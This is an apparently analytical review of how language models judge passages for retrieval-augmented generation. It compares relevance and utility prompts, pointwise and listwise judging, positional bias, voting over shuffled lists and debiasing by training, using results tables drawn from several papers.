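It makes sense that the criterion would affect selection more than ranking, because selection requires a cut-off and "useful" implies a higher one than "relevant". When a model ranks passages, it only has to put them in order, and the gold passage can come first under either criterion.

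ChatGPT also seems to have interpreted "relevant" strictly, as something closer to "useful". The 2024 relevance prompts don't define the word. If ChatGPT had taken it to mean "on topic", it would have selected every passage in an NQ list except perhaps the three weakly relevant ones, and its precision would have been 14% at most. It selected about two passages, with a precision of 37%.

Other relevance prompts define relevance partly by usefulness. The basic prompt in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) uses a scale from two public search evaluations, in which a passage gets the top grade only if it "contains the exact answer". A passage that seems related but doesn't answer the query gets a 1. A model that follows this scale has to grade the chlorophyll passage above the one about tourists, even though the criterion is called relevance. Whether a utility prompt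 gives better choices than a relevance prompt therefore depends a good deal on which relevance prompt is used.

### Do well-written false passages fool the model?

The smoother false passages in MSMARCO-QA could also explain why asking about utility instead of relevance brought no gain there. Zhang and colleagues attribute the dataset's lower utility scores to these passages. They suggest that when ChatGPT judged utility, it rejected passages made by entity substitution because they were incoherent, but the false passages in MSMARCO-QA lacked this sign. The difference should matter less for relevance, since both kinds of false passage are on topic, and the relevance scores for NQ and MSMARCO-QA are close.

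The precision figures fit this explanation better than the F1 scores do. On NQ, the share of selected passages that weren't gold fell by about a third with the utility prompt, from 63% to 43%. On HotpotQA, where the false passages also came from entity substitution, it fell by almost a quarter, from 30% to 23%. On MSMARCO-QA, it fell only from 67% to 63%.

Two open models, Vicuna-13B and Llama2-13B, did worse on MSMARCO-QA than on NQ, so the problem does not seem to be only that ChatGPT was judging its own writing. Vicuna-13B's utility F1 was 45.95% on NQ and 33.79% on MSMARCO-QA. Llama2-7B did better on MSMARCO-QA, but it was not far above chance on either collection.

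Still, the scores treat all wrong choices the same, so we can't tell from them whether ChatGPT chose the false passages or real search results. With the utility prompt, it made about 1.2 wrong choices per question on MSMARCO-QA. Some of these may have been good passages that weren't marked as gold, which Thakur and colleagues found to be common in MS MARCO. If the utility prompt led ChatGPT to keep only one good passage, recall would fall whenever that passage was unmarked. The other differences between the collections could also matter.

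The one MSMARCO-QA example in the paper goes against the explanation. For the definition of the paleo diet, ChatGPT selected the gold passage, two search results and a false passage when judging relevance, but only the gold passage when judging utility. It rejected the false passage even though it was well written, as it had rejected the clumsy one about Gibraltar. This is a single example that the researchers picked, so it is weak evidence compared with the results on 3,121 questions.

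Results on MS MARCO without any invented passages give the explanation some support. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Utility-Focused Annotation*, had two open models label data for training search systems. They combined passages marked by human annotators with similar passages from two retrievers. Each model selected all the relevant passages, drafted an answer from them, and then selected the useful ones from that relevant set.

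| Model | Criterion | Passages selected | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | relevance | 13.8 | 7.1 | 97.6 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | utility | 7.7 | 11.9 | 91.6 | 21 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | relevance | 6.2 | 15.1 | 92.8 | 26 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | utility | 2.9 | 29.5 | 84.8 | 44 |

(The F1 column follows from the published precision and recall.)

Here the utility step greatly improved the balance. It cut Qwen-2.5-32B's selection from 6.2 passages to 2.9 and left recall at 84.8%, whereas a random cut of the same size would have lowered recall to about 43%. We would expect this if the invented passages were the obstacle in GTI. But the models were also newer, had a drafted answer to work from, and judged utility in a second pass over a list they had already filtered. The researchers didn't test a second pass for relevance, which might also have helped.

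A proper test would have to use both kinds of false passage for the same questions and separate how well a passage reads from whether it is true. GTI has no control for how well a passage reads. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) includes a similar control for written-out reasoning. It first breaks the flow by inserting a true but irrelevant sentence, such as one stating that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. It then changes 365 to 100, which makes the sentence false without disturbing the flow any further.

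Chen, Long and colleagues (2025), in *SciRerankBench*, at least measured how their false passages read. They used scientific papers to build a test for rerankers, the programs that reorder search results. A language model rewrote relevant passages with plausible but wrong names, numbers and causes, and each list contained ten of these alongside 90 ordinary candidates. Three annotators with scientific backgrounds rated the false passages 4.94 out of 5 for fluency and 1.17 for factual accuracy. The false passages scored 4.38 for coherence, lower than the other three kinds of passage rated, and Chen and colleagues attributed this to self-contradictions. A careful reader can therefore find clues that a passage is false even when it is fluent.

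Models may also favour some texts for reasons unrelated to truth. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that models gave passages lower relevance labels after summarisation, even though the summaries kept the meaning. Changing sentences between active and passive voice made no systematic difference. The paper also cites earlier work that found that model judges had no general preference for text written by models, so ChatGPT's passages are less likely to have won just because a model wrote them. Their length could still have helped or hurt them.

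Recent models may still have trouble telling true from false. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), two models, Kimi and DeepSeek, scored generated text about 912 items, each in a factual, a fictional and a counterfactual version. Even when told to classify the sentence they were scoring, the models couldn't reliably tell which version it was. Their main task was to check the text against its input data, where ignoring the truth is reasonable, and they weren't choosing between passages. But a judge that can't recognise a counterfactual sentence when asked to is unlikely to reject a passage that contains one.

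### Newer comparisons

Few studies directly compare the two criteria on newer models, and their results don't repeat the pattern of 2024. In *Distilling a Small Utility-Based Passage Selector to Enhance Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B label passages for 100,000 MS MARCO queries. They used the labels to train two versions of the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, one to rank passages by relevance and the other to select useful ones. They then compared the answers that other models wrote from each version's passages.

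On NQ, answer quality did not differ significantly between the utility selector and the relevance ranker when the ranker used its best cut-off. On HotpotQA, the utility selector led to better answers. This reverses the GTI result, where the gain was large on NQ and small on HotpotQA, but that result measured finding gold passages, not answer quality. The selector also has a practical advantage because it automatically sets the number of passages to keep for each question, whereas someone has to tune the ranker's cut-off.

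On SpecUBench, Zhang and colleagues compared utility rankings only with the retriever's original order. Without a drafted answer, the four models improved on that order by 6.6 to 13.8 points of NDCG@5. The retriever ranks by relevance, but it is also much worse than the models at interpreting text, so the gain could come from better interpretation rather than from asking about utility. The same models might have done as well if prompted to rank by relevance.

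*LLM-Driven Usefulness Labeling for IR Evaluation* (2025) found that models had difficulty judging usefulness when a document was highly relevant but of little use, or the reverse. It compared the labels of five models with existing usefulness labels for documents from real search sessions. In these mixed cases, most of the correlations between the two sets of labels were weak and positive, and a few were negative. Splitting the data this way tends to lower correlations because it leaves less variation within each group. The study also measured usefulness to a person searching, not to a model writing an answer. Still, these cases matter most for distinguishing usefulness from relevance, and prompting for usefulness didn't make the models good at them.

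The newest GTI scores are for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025. Its utility F1 on the NQ lists was 41.82% when it selected passages directly and 55.96% when it reasoned at length first. Gpt-3.5-turbo scored higher, at 59.37%, without writing an answer. There is no relevance F1 for Qwen3-8B to compare with its utility scores. Nobody appears to have published GTI scores for the frontier models of 2025 or 2026 with either kind of prompt.

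## Does seeing the whole list at once improve the judgement?

A model that sees one passage at a time has no other passage to check it against. If the right-to-buy passage is altered to date the Housing Act to 1985, it is still on topic and still gives an answer, so a model that doesn't know the correct date has good reason to call it useful. If the prompt also contains the original, the model can at least notice that the dates conflict. A list can help, too, with passages that answer a question only together, such as the two needed to find out where the director of *Jaws* was born. A model that judges all the passages in one call can also apply the same standard to each, whereas its strictness may vary across ten separate calls.

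Judging passages as a list also has disadvantages. The prompt is much longer, so there is more text to distract the model from the sentence that matters. The output is also harder to produce, because a model ranking ten passages has to write ten numbers in order, each exactly once, while a pointwise judge only has to write yes or no. If the model stops after three numbers, it can lose credit even if it interpreted every passage correctly. A passage's position in the list can also affect how the model judges it.

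### RankGPT and the sliding window

Two groups proposed ranking whole lists with a language model in 2023, within two weeks of each other. The better-known method is RankGPT, introduced by Sun, Yan and colleagues (2023) in *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* RankGPT numbers the passages and asks the model to order them by relevance, as in 2 > 3 > 1, without scores or an explanation.

Search systems often need to rank a hundred passages, which was more than gpt-3.5-turbo could read at once. Sun and colleagues therefore had it rank twenty at a time, working from the bottom of the retriever's list to the top:

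1. The model ranks the passages in places 81 to 100.
2. The window moves up ten places. The model now ranks places 71 to 90, which hold ten new passages and the ten best from the first window.
3. The window keeps moving up by ten until the model has ranked places 1 to 20.

Each window passes its ten best passages to the next, so a passage at the bottom can reach the top in a single pass. If the model made no mistakes, the ten best passages would end up at the top in the right order, but the rest might still be out of order. The procedure resembles bubble sort, in which items move up a list step by step. It takes nine windows, although the paper counts ten calls per question. Pointwise calls can all run at the same time, but each window has to wait for the one before, so GPT-4 took about 32 seconds per question. Each question cost about 60 cents.

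Sun and colleagues compared ranking passages in a list with making yes/no judgements, using 43 questions from a public search evaluation, the TREC Deep Learning Track of 2019. The OpenAI model text-davinci-003 scored an NDCG@10 of 61.50% when it ranked lists. It scored 50.58% when it judged passages one at a time and software sorted them by the verdict and its probability. Sun and colleagues suggest that ranking lists works better because the model can compare passages directly and pick up small differences, and because it understands the question better after reading several passages that complement each other.

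The yes/no result is suspiciously low, though. BM25, the word-matching formula that supplied the passages, also scored 50.58%, and the two methods' NDCG@1 and NDCG@5 scores also match to two decimal places. The yes/no judgements apparently left BM25's order unchanged. The comparison therefore shows that ranking a list worked, but it is weak evidence of how well a good pointwise method could do.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the rankings depended on memory. They wrote 21 questions about events after GPT-4's release, such as which film won the Palme d'Or in 2023, and confirmed that the models they tested couldn't answer any of them unaided. They then shuffled twenty search results for each question and had the models rank them. GPT-4's ranking had an NDCG@1 of 85.71% and gpt-3.5-turbo's had 76.19%, against 33.33% for BM25. The test is small and includes no invented passages, but the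 models can't have ranked the results by looking for an answer they already knew.

Malformed output was mainly a problem for the older models. Over 97 questions, text-davinci-003 left out 280 passages, gpt-3.5-turbo left out 153, and GPT-4 left out only one. The 153 omissions are less than 1% of the roughly 17,500 places in the windows, and the researchers' software put the missing passages back at the end. GPT-4 refused to rank more often than the others, 11 times. Refusals included replies that none of the passages was directly relevant. Such a reply is correct when a search has found nothing useful, though Sun and colleagues list it as unexpected behaviour.

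Showing the model more passages at once, in a wider window, didn't clearly help. With a version of gpt-3.5-turbo that accepts longer prompts, NDCG@10 was 67.05% for windows of 20 passages and 65.57% for windows of 80. The test had 43 questions, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Small open models had more trouble with lists. Vicuna-13B scored 49.08% when it ranked BM25's top twenty passages, slightly worse than BM25's original order.

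### Choosing a subset

Zhang and colleagues tested five models on the GTI lists, comparing pointwise and listwise-set prompts for judging utility. ChatGPT again means gpt-3.5-turbo, and all five models are long out of date.

| F1 | NQ, pointwise | NQ, listwise | HotpotQA, pointwise | HotpotQA, listwise | MSMARCO-QA, pointwise | MSMARCO-QA, listwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36.10 | 64.14 | 46.05 | 57.97 | 37.64 | 46.57 |
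| Llama2-7B | 29.80 | 22.23 | 39.98 | 41.44 | 24.83 | 28.59 |
| Llama2-13B | 23.88 | 32.10 | 23.31 | 46.04 | 24.31 | 25.12 |
| Vicuna-7B | 23.62 | 26.42 | 52.67 | 45.10 | 23.29 | 24.19 |
| Vicuna-13B | 25.62 | 45.95 | 49.70 | 52.62 | 24.66 | 33.79 |
| Selecting everything | 18 | 18 | 39 | 39 | 20 | 20 |

(The paper prints 41.00 for ChatGPT's pointwise F1 on NQ, but the precision and recall beside it, 22.40% and 92.97%, give 36.10. The other figures for ChatGPT agree with their precision and recall.)

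F1 was higher with lists in 13 of the 15 comparisons. ChatGPT's F1 rose by 28 points on NQ, 12 on HotpotQA and 9 on MSMARCO-QA. Some of that gain might have come from asking for an answer in the listwise prompts, but probably not much on NQ, because ChatGPT's F1 was still 59.37% in the follow-up study, where it selected from the NQ lists without writing an answer.

The number of passages that each model selected explains most of the difference. For NQ, dividing recall by precision again gives an estimate.

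| NQ | Pointwise: precision | Recall | Passages selected | Listwise: precision | Recall | Passages selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 22.40 | 92.97 | 4.2 | 57.19 | 73.00 | 1.3 |
| Llama2-7B | 18.25 | 81.27 | 4.5 | 15.46 | 39.56 | 2.6 |
| Llama2-13B | 17.69 | 36.71 | 2.1 | 27.56 | 38.43 | 1.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 13.39 | 100.00 | 7.5 | 18.67 | 45.14 | 2.4 |
| Vicuna-13B | 15.02 | 86.96 | 5.8 | 35.24 | 66.02 | 1.9 |

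Zhang and colleagues noticed that every model except Llama2-13B tended to accept too many passages as useful when judging them one at a time. Vicuna-7B accepted every gold passage, but it accepted about 7.5 passages out of ten.

ChatGPT's pointwise scores are close to those of a judge that accepts the gold passage and its three altered copies and rejects the rest. Such a judge would have a precision of 25%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 40%. We would expect this if each false passage looked like a good answer on its own and the conflict showed up only in a list. But we can't tell from the scores which passages ChatGPT accepted, and a model that reads carefully should reject the "Gibraltar" kind even on its own.

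On HotpotQA, ChatGPT was selective with either prompt. It found 46% of the gold passages both ways, but its precision rose from 46% with pointwise prompts to 77% with lists. With lists, it selected about one fewer useless passage per question while finding as many gold ones. Lists didn't help it find more of the passages that a multi-hop question needs, although seeing them together should have helped with that.

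Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models judge better with lists than with single passages. The two exceptions are both small models, Llama2-7B on NQ and Vicuna-7B on HotpotQA. Llama2-7B chose fewer passages from a list than it accepted one by one, but a smaller share of them were gold, so it judged worse with lists. Vicuna-7B scored higher with pointwise prompts, but this is weaker evidence against lists. The HotpotQA lists have 2.4 gold passages on average, which favours a model that accepts many passages, and Vicuna-7B's precision was higher with lists.

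A model also seems to need some ability to make use of a list. On NQ, the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna scored 20 F1 points higher than the 7-billion version with lists, but only 2 points higher with single passages. The same increase in size raised Llama2's score by 10 points with lists and lowered it by 6 with single passages.

### Ranking by pairs or by list

Pairwise prompts also let the model compare passages, but without the long input or complicated output. The model answers 45 easy questions instead of one hard one, and software combines the answers into a ranking.

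| NDCG@1 | NQ, pairs | NQ, list | HotpotQA, pairs | HotpotQA, list | MSMARCO-QA, pairs | MSMARCO-QA, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 57.11 | 57.80 | 74.67 | 78.28 | 29.89 | 40.07 |
| Llama2-7B | 13.53 | 7.66 | 29.18 | 24.03 | 11.49 | 4.69 |
| Llama2-13B | 16.96 | 6.93 | 31.02 | 20.10 | 14.64 | 6.89 |
| Vicuna-7B | 10.03 | 10.22 | 26.11 | 27.66 | 11.22 | 12.14 |
| Vicuna-13B | 12.37 | 34.93 | 29.45 | 67.62 | 12.27 | 22.91 |
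| Random order | 10 | 10 | 24 | 24 | 11 | 11 |

ChatGPT put a gold passage first at least as often when it judged the whole list at once as when it compared passages in pairs. The two methods tied on NQ, and the list method was ahead by about four points on HotpotQA and ten on MSMARCO-QA. It also needed only one call, compared with 45 for the pairs.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the three weaker models, Vicuna-7B and the two versions of Llama2, judge better with pairs than with lists. The evidence is weak because nearly all the scores are close to chance. On NQ, Vicuna-7B scored about 10% with both pairs and lists, which is what random ordering would score. With 1,863 questions, Llama2's pairwise scores of 13.53% and 16.96% are too far above 10% to be luck, but Llama2 still put a useless passage first for more than four out of five questions.

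Llama2's listwise rankings were worse than random. On NQ, Llama2-13B's NDCG@5 was 12.52%, against 29.5% for a random order. Poor judgement alone wouldn't usually cause this, and neither would a habit such as always naming the first passage, because the gold passage is equally likely to be anywhere in the list. Incomplete output is a likelier explanation than a preference for the false passages, since a model would get a low score like this if many of its rankings stopped after a passage or two. If so, comparing passages in pairs helped Llama2 mostly because it didn't have to write out a ranking.

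Vicuna-13B had the opposite problem, scoring close to chance with pairs on all three collections but well above it with lists (67.62% on HotpotQA against 29.45%). Nearly always picking the first passage of each pair would produce similar pairwise scores, but the paper doesn't report whether Vicuna-13B did this.

### Newer models on SpecUBench

SpecUBench compares pointwise and listwise selection again, with four newer models and twenty passages instead of ten. The scores below are for prompts that include a pseudo-answer the model drafted from all twenty passages.

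| F1 | Form | 2WikiQA | TriviaQA | MS MARCO-FQA | FEVER | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | pointwise | 39.70 | 63.05 | 44.29 | 42.45 | 47.44 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | listwise | 39.91 | 60.28 | 47.13 | 52.72 | 49.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | pointwise | 26.51 | 69.40 | 49.14 | 45.83 | 46.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | listwise | 37.95 | 69.66 | 52.24 | 59.22 | 53.99 |
| Qwen3-14B | pointwise | 23.56 | 71.59 | 48.91 | 62.24 | 47.02 |
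| Qwen3-14B | listwise | 40.67 | 69.70 | 50.15 | 63.64 | 54.13 |
| Qwen3-32B | pointwise | 24.28 | 67.64 | 48.65 | 49.34 | 43.85 |
| Qwen3-32B | listwise | 39.88 | 64.62 | 53.36 | 44.15 | 50.79 |

(The overall scores also cover NQ and HotpotQA. The printed scores for those two collections are identical in all sixteen rows, which can hardly be right, so the table omits them.)

Overall, every model scored higher when it saw the whole list at once, by seven to eight points for the Qwen3 models and 2.4 points for Llama 3.1-8B. Zhang and colleagues say this is because a list shows how passages depend on each other.

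However, much of the lead for lists comes from one collection, 2WikiQA, which supplies nearly a third of the benchmark's questions before exclusions. On its multi-hop questions, the Qwen3 models scored 11 to 17 points higher with lists. On the other three collections in the table, Qwen3-14B's gains and losses from lists almost cancel out, and Qwen3-32B did slightly worse with lists on average. Pointwise prompts did better on TriviaQA for every model except Qwen3-8B, which did about equally well with both forms. On FEVER, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B gained a lot from lists, but Qwen3-32B lost five points.

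Llama 3.1-8B gained almost nothing from seeing the whole list on 2WikiQA, whose questions are multi-hop. The kind of question therefore can't be the whole explanation for when lists help, although it makes sense that they would help most with multi-hop questions.

The pseudo-answer narrows the gap between listwise and pointwise judging for the larger models. Adding it reduced the listwise lead from 11.6 points for Qwen3-14B and 12.0 for Qwen3-32B to about seven points for each. The pseudo-answer is drafted from all twenty passages, so it gives a pointwise judge some of the information a list would have provided.

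Listwise judging also has a weakness that the F1 scores don't show, because they exclude questions for which no passage is useful. On those questions, Zhang and colleagues found that every method selected too many passages and that listwise methods were the worst. This reverses the 2024 pattern, in which models too often judged single passages useful. The newer prompts define usefulness more strictly, which may have made the pointwise judges more cautious, while a request to choose from a list may imply that at least one passage is useful.

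If no passage is useful because the model already knew the answer, selecting one usually wastes only a little computation. But if the search failed, the selected passages may mislead the model, so a judge that can reject all of them is more useful than its F1 score suggests.

### Does a finer scale close the gap?

The pointwise prompts in both benchmarks allow only yes or no. This is a serious problem for ranking, because all the passages that get a yes are tied unless the software can also read the model's probabilities. In *Likert or Not*, Godfrey, Nie and colleagues at Thomson Reuters (2025) tested whether finer scales would help, though they studied relevance rather than utility.

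GPT-4o scored the top 100 BM25 results for each question in ten public collections, one passage at a time, on scales with 2 to 11 points. Each point had a description. On the longest scale, 10 meant a "perfect match" that covers every aspect of the query, and 1 meant a passage that merely contains a keyword from it. For comparison, GPT-4o also ranked lists of passages using a sliding window.

| Method | NDCG@10, average of ten collections |
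|---|---|
| Single passages, 2-point scale | 52.7 |
| Single passages, 3-point scale | 55.8 |
| Single passages, 5-point scale | 56.8 |
| Single passages, 7-point scale | 57.4 |
| Single passages, 11-point scale | 57.1 |
| Lists | 58.5 |

(The averages follow from the paper's scores for each collection.)

When the rating scale had two levels, judging passages one at a time scored almost six points lower than judging them as a list. Increasing the scale to eleven levels cut the gap to 1.4 points, a reduction of about three quarters. Most of the improvement came from the first few levels added.

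Godfrey and colleagues then repeated the comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1-405B, using the 11-point scale. Across all four models and ten collections, judging the whole list at once was significantly better in only 9 of the 40 combinations of model and collection. All nine involved the same three collections, so the advantage seemed to depend more on the questions and documents than on the model.

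These results may understate the value of lists. The public collections are old, and the models may have seen them in training. Godfrey and colleagues point out that a model that had memorised which documents were relevant would do well with either form, so the two would score similarly. They therefore built two new collections from US tax and accounting documents, with 334 questions and expert labels. On these collections, lists were significantly better in all but one comparison. The gains were one to three points for GPT-4o and about five to six for Llama 3.1-405B. Memorisation could explain why these results differ from those on public data, but so could the specialised subject.

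Godfrey and colleagues also tested whether lists produce better scores for individual passages, as opposed to better rankings. They changed the listwise prompt to ask for a score from 0 to 10 for each passage as well as the order, which barely affected the rankings. They then checked how well the scores separated relevant from irrelevant passages in the public collections, using two standard measures that don't require a fixed cut-off. On each measure, scores from lists were significantly better than pointwise scores in 10 of the 40 combinations, but they were significantly worse in 15 on one measure and 17 on the other.

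One possible reason is that a model scores a passage partly by comparing it with the others in the list. The best passage in a poor list may then get a high score, even though it would get a low one among good passages. This would also help explain why models given listwise prompts select too many passages when none in the list are useful. A list may give the model a common standard for judging the passages in it, but that standard can change from one list to the next.

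Pointwise scoring also uses fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) when there are many candidates. Scoring in lists used about 3.4 times as many, because it needed overlapping windows and repeated passes. With only ten or twenty candidates, all in one prompt, this disadvantage disappears.

Scoring utility on a finer scale could break ties and also correct for a model that judges too many passages useful, since a system builder could keep only passages that score, say, 8 or more. Neither GTI nor SpecUBench tests this, so both show an advantage for lists only over yes/no prompts.

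The two forms can also work in sequence. Godfrey and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which the open model Mixtral-8x7B first scored passages one by one to filter out irrelevant ones, then ranked the rest as a list. The filter greatly improved Mixtral's rankings, though they remained worse than GPT-4's. In a RAG system, a filter like this could reject every passage when the search has failed. Otherwise, the model would only have to rank the passages that remain.

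## How much does the order of the passages change the verdict?

The order of the passages in a listwise prompt doesn't affect which passage answers the question, so a reliable judge would select the same ones in any order. The GTI scores for lists in the previous two sections are averages over random orders, which hide any effect of position. To measure that effect, Zhang and colleagues put the gold passage at the same position in every list, scored their five models, and repeated the test with the gold passage at other positions.

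The scores of all five models varied a good deal, but in different ways.

| Model | Task | Score as the gold passage moved down the list |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | selecting | fell, then rose |
| Llama2-13B | selecting | rose, then fell |
| Vicuna-13B | selecting | highest in the middle |
| Vicuna-13B | ranking | fell steadily |
| Vicuna-7B | ranking | good at one place, almost zero elsewhere |

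No single passage order would suit all of these models. Vicuna-13B even favoured different positions for the two tasks. Knowing a model's favoured position wouldn't help a system builder much, because putting the best passage there requires knowing which passage is best.

Vicuna-7B's pattern explains its chance-level scores. A model that always ranks the third passage first, for example, gets an NDCG@1 of 100% when the gold passage is third and 0% when it is anywhere else. Over shuffled lists of ten passages, its average is 10%, about what Vicuna-7B scored on NQ. Vicuna-7B was probably ranking passages by their position, with little regard to their content.

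Zhang and colleagues also tested whether ChatGPT did better with the question before or after the passages. The question's position mattered less, and neither position was consistently better, although one might expect the question to work better at the start because language models process text from left to right and could then read each passage with the question in mind. On NQ, selecting passages worked better with the question first, but ranking them worked better with the passages first. On MSMARCO-QA, ranking worked better with the question first. Given these mixed results, the researchers put the question first in all their other tests.

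### Voting over shuffled lists

Their remedy for the effect of position is *k-sampling*, which judges the same passages in k random orders and combines the results:

1. Shuffle the candidate passages.
2. Give the model the shuffled list and record which passages it selects.
3. Repeat the first two steps until the model has judged k orders.
4. Count how many times the model selected each passage.
5. Find the most common number of passages in a selection, and keep that many, starting with the passage that has the most votes.

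Suppose a model judges the ten passages about leaves in five different orders. Passages 3 and 8 are gold, and passage 5 is the one about tourists.

| Order | Passages selected | Number selected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3, 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3, 6, 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 5, 8 | 2 |

Passage 3 gets four votes, passage 8 gets three, passage 5 gets two and passage 6 gets one. The most common number of passages selected per order is two, so the method keeps the two with the most votes, passages 3 and 8. Only one of the five orders produced that selection.

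Zhang and colleagues tested k-sampling on real search results by scoring the answers generated from the selected passages. On NQ, ChatGPT's answers had an F1 of 58.01% when it saw the passages in one order, 58.97% with five orders and 59.66% with ten. The gain from ten orders is 1.65 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 2.84%. With 1,863 questions, each score has a sampling error of about one point, but the error on the difference is smaller because the scores come from the same questions. Vicuna-13B's answers improved by a similar amount, so the gain is probably real.

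Judging the passages in ten orders takes ten calls instead of one. The calls can run at the same time, but the model processes every passage ten times, which is slightly more passage text than in the pairwise form that the researchers considered too expensive. Pairwise judging also led to better answers from ChatGPT on NQ, with an F1 of 62.06%, although the researchers say that k-sampling beat everything except the gold passages.

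The researchers attribute the gain to a weaker dependence on position, but they didn't repeat the fixed-position test with voting, so it is unclear how much voting reduced that dependence. They also didn't compare ten shuffled lists with ten judgements of the same list. If the model's output was partly random, voting could have helped just by cancelling random mistakes.

The same idea works for full rankings. In *Found in the Middle*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) shuffled a list several times, had a model rank each version, and computed the ranking closest to all the results. This improved GPT-3.5's scores by up to 7–18% on five datasets for sorting and passage ranking.

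### What voting can and cannot remove

Frohmann, Akbar Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, split the score that a model gives a passage into two parts:

score(x, π) = μ(x) + δ(x, π)

x is the question with its candidates, and π is the order of the list. The first part, μ, is the average score over all possible orders. The second part, δ, is what a particular order adds to or subtracts from that average, so it averages zero over all orders. Averaging scores from more orders therefore shrinks δ and leaves μ unchanged. Voting has much the same effect on yes/no selections.

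Voting over several orders strengthens the model's average preference, μ, even when that preference is wrong. Suppose a list contains a gold passage and a convincing false one, and the model always selects exactly one of the two. If it selects the gold passage in 60% of orders, a majority vote over five random orders will be right 68% of the time. If it selects the gold passage in only 40% of orders, the vote will be right 32% of the time, which is worse than using a single random order.

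Voting across different passage orders would help a model like Vicuna-7B little. Because the model tends to choose whichever passage is in a certain position, its votes would be spread evenly over the passages and chance would decide the winner. Voting also can't stop a model from selecting too much when no passage is useful, because if the model selects something in every order, the vote will select something too.

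Even when voting removes the effect of position, the answers may not improve much. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) studied models that answered questions from five retrieved passages. In controlled tests with one relevant passage among mostly harmless ones, moving the relevant passage changed accuracy by up to five points. With real search results, none of the arrangements they tried did significantly better than a random order. The researchers attribute this to good retrievers also placing misleading passages near the top, so an arrangement that favours the relevant passages also favours the misleading ones. The study tested how well models answer questions, but a judge that favours passages in certain positions would have the same problem.

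Judging each list in two orders, and adding more only when the two results disagree, might save calls, but it may miss lists that are unstable in other orders. In *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, Du (2026) tested two 7-billion-parameter models that ranked lists of films and short videos to recommend. The disagreement between two orders predicted the disagreement among four new ones only weakly, with correlations from −0.06 to 0.28. The correlations rose to between 0.60 and 0.72 when the four orders included the original two, but then the two measurements shared some of the same data.

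### Training a model to ignore position

Voting requires extra calls for every question, whereas training happens only once. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Zephyr to rank passages regardless of where they appear in the list. Rerankers like this one tend to favour passages near the start, and the researchers propose two causes.

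One reason the order of the passages can change the verdict is the model's architecture. In many models, attention weakens with distance, and the earliest words get a disproportionate share of it. Another reason is the training data. Rerankers usually learn from lists in a retriever's order, where the relevant passages tend to be near the top, so a model can learn to favour passages near the top instead of assessing their content.

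Their method, DebiasFirst, has two parts. The simpler part shuffles each training list, divides it into groups and rotates the groups. With twenty passages in four groups, for example, a passage in place 3 would also appear in places 8, 13 and 18 as the groups rotate. Relevant passages therefore appear throughout the lists the model trains on.

The other part, *inverse propensity calibration*, changes how much each training example counts:

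1. The researchers took the top twenty passages for 3,000 queries, shuffled each list ten times, and had an existing reranker rank all 30,000 lists.
2. They counted how often a passage in input place p ended up at rank r. Because the lists were shuffled, a reranker that ignored position would move passages to the top equally often from every place. The share of passages that made each move is its propensity, ω(p, r).
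3. During training, the model learns from pairs of passages. The weight of a pair, with input places p₁ and p₂ and correct ranks r₁ and r₂, is

weight = 1 ÷ [(r₁ + r₂) × ω(p₁, r₁) × ω(p₂, r₂)]

The sum r₁ + r₂ gives more weight to pairs near the top of the correct ranking. The propensities give less weight to moves that the biased reranker makes often. Suppose it moved passages to the top four times as often from place 1 as from place 20. Other things being equal, an example with the best passage in place 20 would then count four times as much as one with the best passage in place 1.

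Qiao and colleagues tested versions of the model with and without each part. The scores below are averages over ten public collections.

| Training | NDCG@10, retriever's order | NDCG@10, shuffled | Loss from shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original lists only | 50.2 | 40.3 | 9.9 |
| Randomly shuffled lists added | 51.6 | 49.8 | 1.8 |
| Rotated lists added | 51.9 | 51.9 | 0.0 |
| Calibration without rotated lists | 52.5 | 51.9 | 0.6 |
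| DebiasFirst (both parts) | 52.4 | 52.0 | 0.4 |

The results strongly support the second cause, since changing only the order of the training lists removed nearly all the loss. Either part of the method alone was almost enough. The first cause remains a hypothesis because every version had the same architecture. But training data for rerankers can't explain all the effects of position, because general-purpose models not trained specifically to rank passages show them too.

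Removing the preference for early passages has a small drawback. DebiasFirst's score stayed nearly level wherever researchers placed a relevant passage in a list of twenty, but three other rerankers beat it when the passage was in one of the first three places. A good retriever often puts relevant passages there, so a bias towards early passages can happen to produce the right ranking.

Training also compared well with voting. On the 2019 questions of the TREC Deep Learning Track, DebiasFirst was given one shuffled order at a time, and with each of the twenty orders it ranked passages better than an ordinary reranker did after combining rankings from many orders. On the 2020 questions, it did worse with three of the twenty orders. Combining rankings also improved DebiasFirst, but by less than it improved the ordinary reranker.

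A third approach is to build a model that can't use the order. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) points out that training against the bias still leaves the order available to the model, and proposes a reranker for recommendations that scores the candidates without it. But such designs limit how far the model can compare candidates with each other, and that comparison is the main reason for putting them in one prompt. When Frohmann and colleagues tried a similar mechanism with their own scoring method, ranking quality and stability got worse.

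### Equal scores, different choices

A model can score equally well wherever the relevant passage appears and still be unreliable. For example, a judge that selected passages at random would do equally badly with the relevant passage in any position. A fixed-position test would therefore show no bias, even though the judge's selections would change from run to run.

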